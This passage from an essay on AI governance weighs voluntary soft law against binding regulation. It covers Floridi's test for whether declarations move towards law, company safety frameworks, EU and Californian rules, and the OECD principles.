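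A minimum standard is the obvious remedy, because a company can't avoid it by promising less. The EU Code has one and the FRONTIER Act would create one, while California requires little more than that companies address a list of subjects. The European approach is better on this point. But the Code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, and setting that level was among the weakest parts of the frameworks SaferAI assessed.

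### Moving towards law, or standing in for it

Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, distinguishes two kinds of soft law. Iterative soft law moves step by step towards binding rules, as the privacy guidelines did before the GDPR. Substitutive soft law takes the place of enforcement and becomes an end in itself. He thinks international AI governance is now mostly substitutive.

He argues that declarations, like money, lose value when too many are issued. A first declaration may create a consensus, but a tenth with no penalties attached mainly shows that nobody intends to go further. Companies keep attending the summits because it takes little effort and refusing would look bad. The public assumes that somebody is in charge. Campaigners know better, but they spend their time on advisory panels, and politicians can answer demands for a law by saying that work is under way.

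He suggests four signs that a text is moving towards law:

- It has an expiry date or a review.
- It is explicitly a preparation for a binding instrument, with a timetable.
- It gives particular tasks to identifiable people or organisations.
- It requires some monitoring or reporting.

He thinks a text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive, but one with all four can still fail if political support collapses. He applies the test to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and to the declarations from the summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and classes all five as substitutive. The OECD AI Principles are a partial exception, because the OECD already had a system of peer review and the EU had the power to legislate.

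The test is useful, but Floridi applies it too harshly in places. He says UNESCO's recommendation has no monitoring, whereas Pasqua notes it asks member states for periodic reports. The Seoul summit is a more serious problem for Floridi. He counts its ministerial statement as substitutive, yet the companies' central promise at that summit, to publish a safety framework, became a legal duty in California only 16 months later. The Council of Europe's AI convention, open for signature since September 2024, is a binding treaty that grew out of several years of non-binding preparatory work. Floridi writes that his argument would fail if successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. These cases don't establish that, but they are the kind of evidence he asks for.

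His evidence of harm is also uneven. He cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which unlawfully calculated welfare debts by averaging people's incomes, as an example from a country with AI ethics principles. But the scheme started in 2016 and Australia adopted its principles in 2019, so they can hardly have given its victims false confidence for most of that time. His account of the technology industry between 2004 and 2019 is more convincing. He advised or sat on several of the companies' ethics bodies, and concludes with regret that none of them really changed senior leaders' decisions and that only legislation did.

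Company frameworks can be read both as a step towards regulation and as a way of limiting it. Legislators in California, New York and Brussels took up an idea that companies had developed voluntarily, and a law can only require a company to follow its framework if people already know roughly what a framework is. But the resulting American laws enforce the companies' own standards, and they arrived after stricter proposals had failed. Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky models. Floridi warns that frontier companies can cite their own charters as evidence that public regulation is unnecessary. The frameworks seem to have had a milder effect here, giving politicians a weaker law that they were willing to sign. Without them, the states might have passed stronger laws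 or none at all, and given the 2024 veto, no law is at least as likely as a stronger one.

### Is soft law faster and more adaptable?

Pasqua defends soft law as a "living laboratory", where governments and companies can test ideas such as risk assessments before they become compulsory. He also thinks it can keep up with a technology that changes faster than legislation. The OECD's record supports his point about speed, at least for a first text. Its principles took less than a year, while the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, and many of the Act's duties were set to apply even later.

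Revision was slower. The OECD took four and a half years to change its definition of AI, and did so a year after ChatGPT had made AI-generated content widely familiar. The American statute of 2020, which copied the earlier version, still refers only to predictions, recommendations and decisions that serve human-defined objectives. When a legislature copies soft law, it also becomes responsible for updating the copy, which it often neglects to do.

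Pasqua accepts that companies and states may ignore voluntary guidelines under commercial or political pressure, and that only binding law can prohibit an abuse or give its victims a remedy. He therefore wants to combine the two. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are an example. The duty and the fines are in the AI Act, which is hard to amend, and the details are in a Code that experts can revise without new legislation. NIH did much the same when it kept its DNA rules in guidelines and the penalty in its grants. California also put the penalty in a statute and the details in a document that is easy to change, but the company facing the penalty makes the changes to that document.
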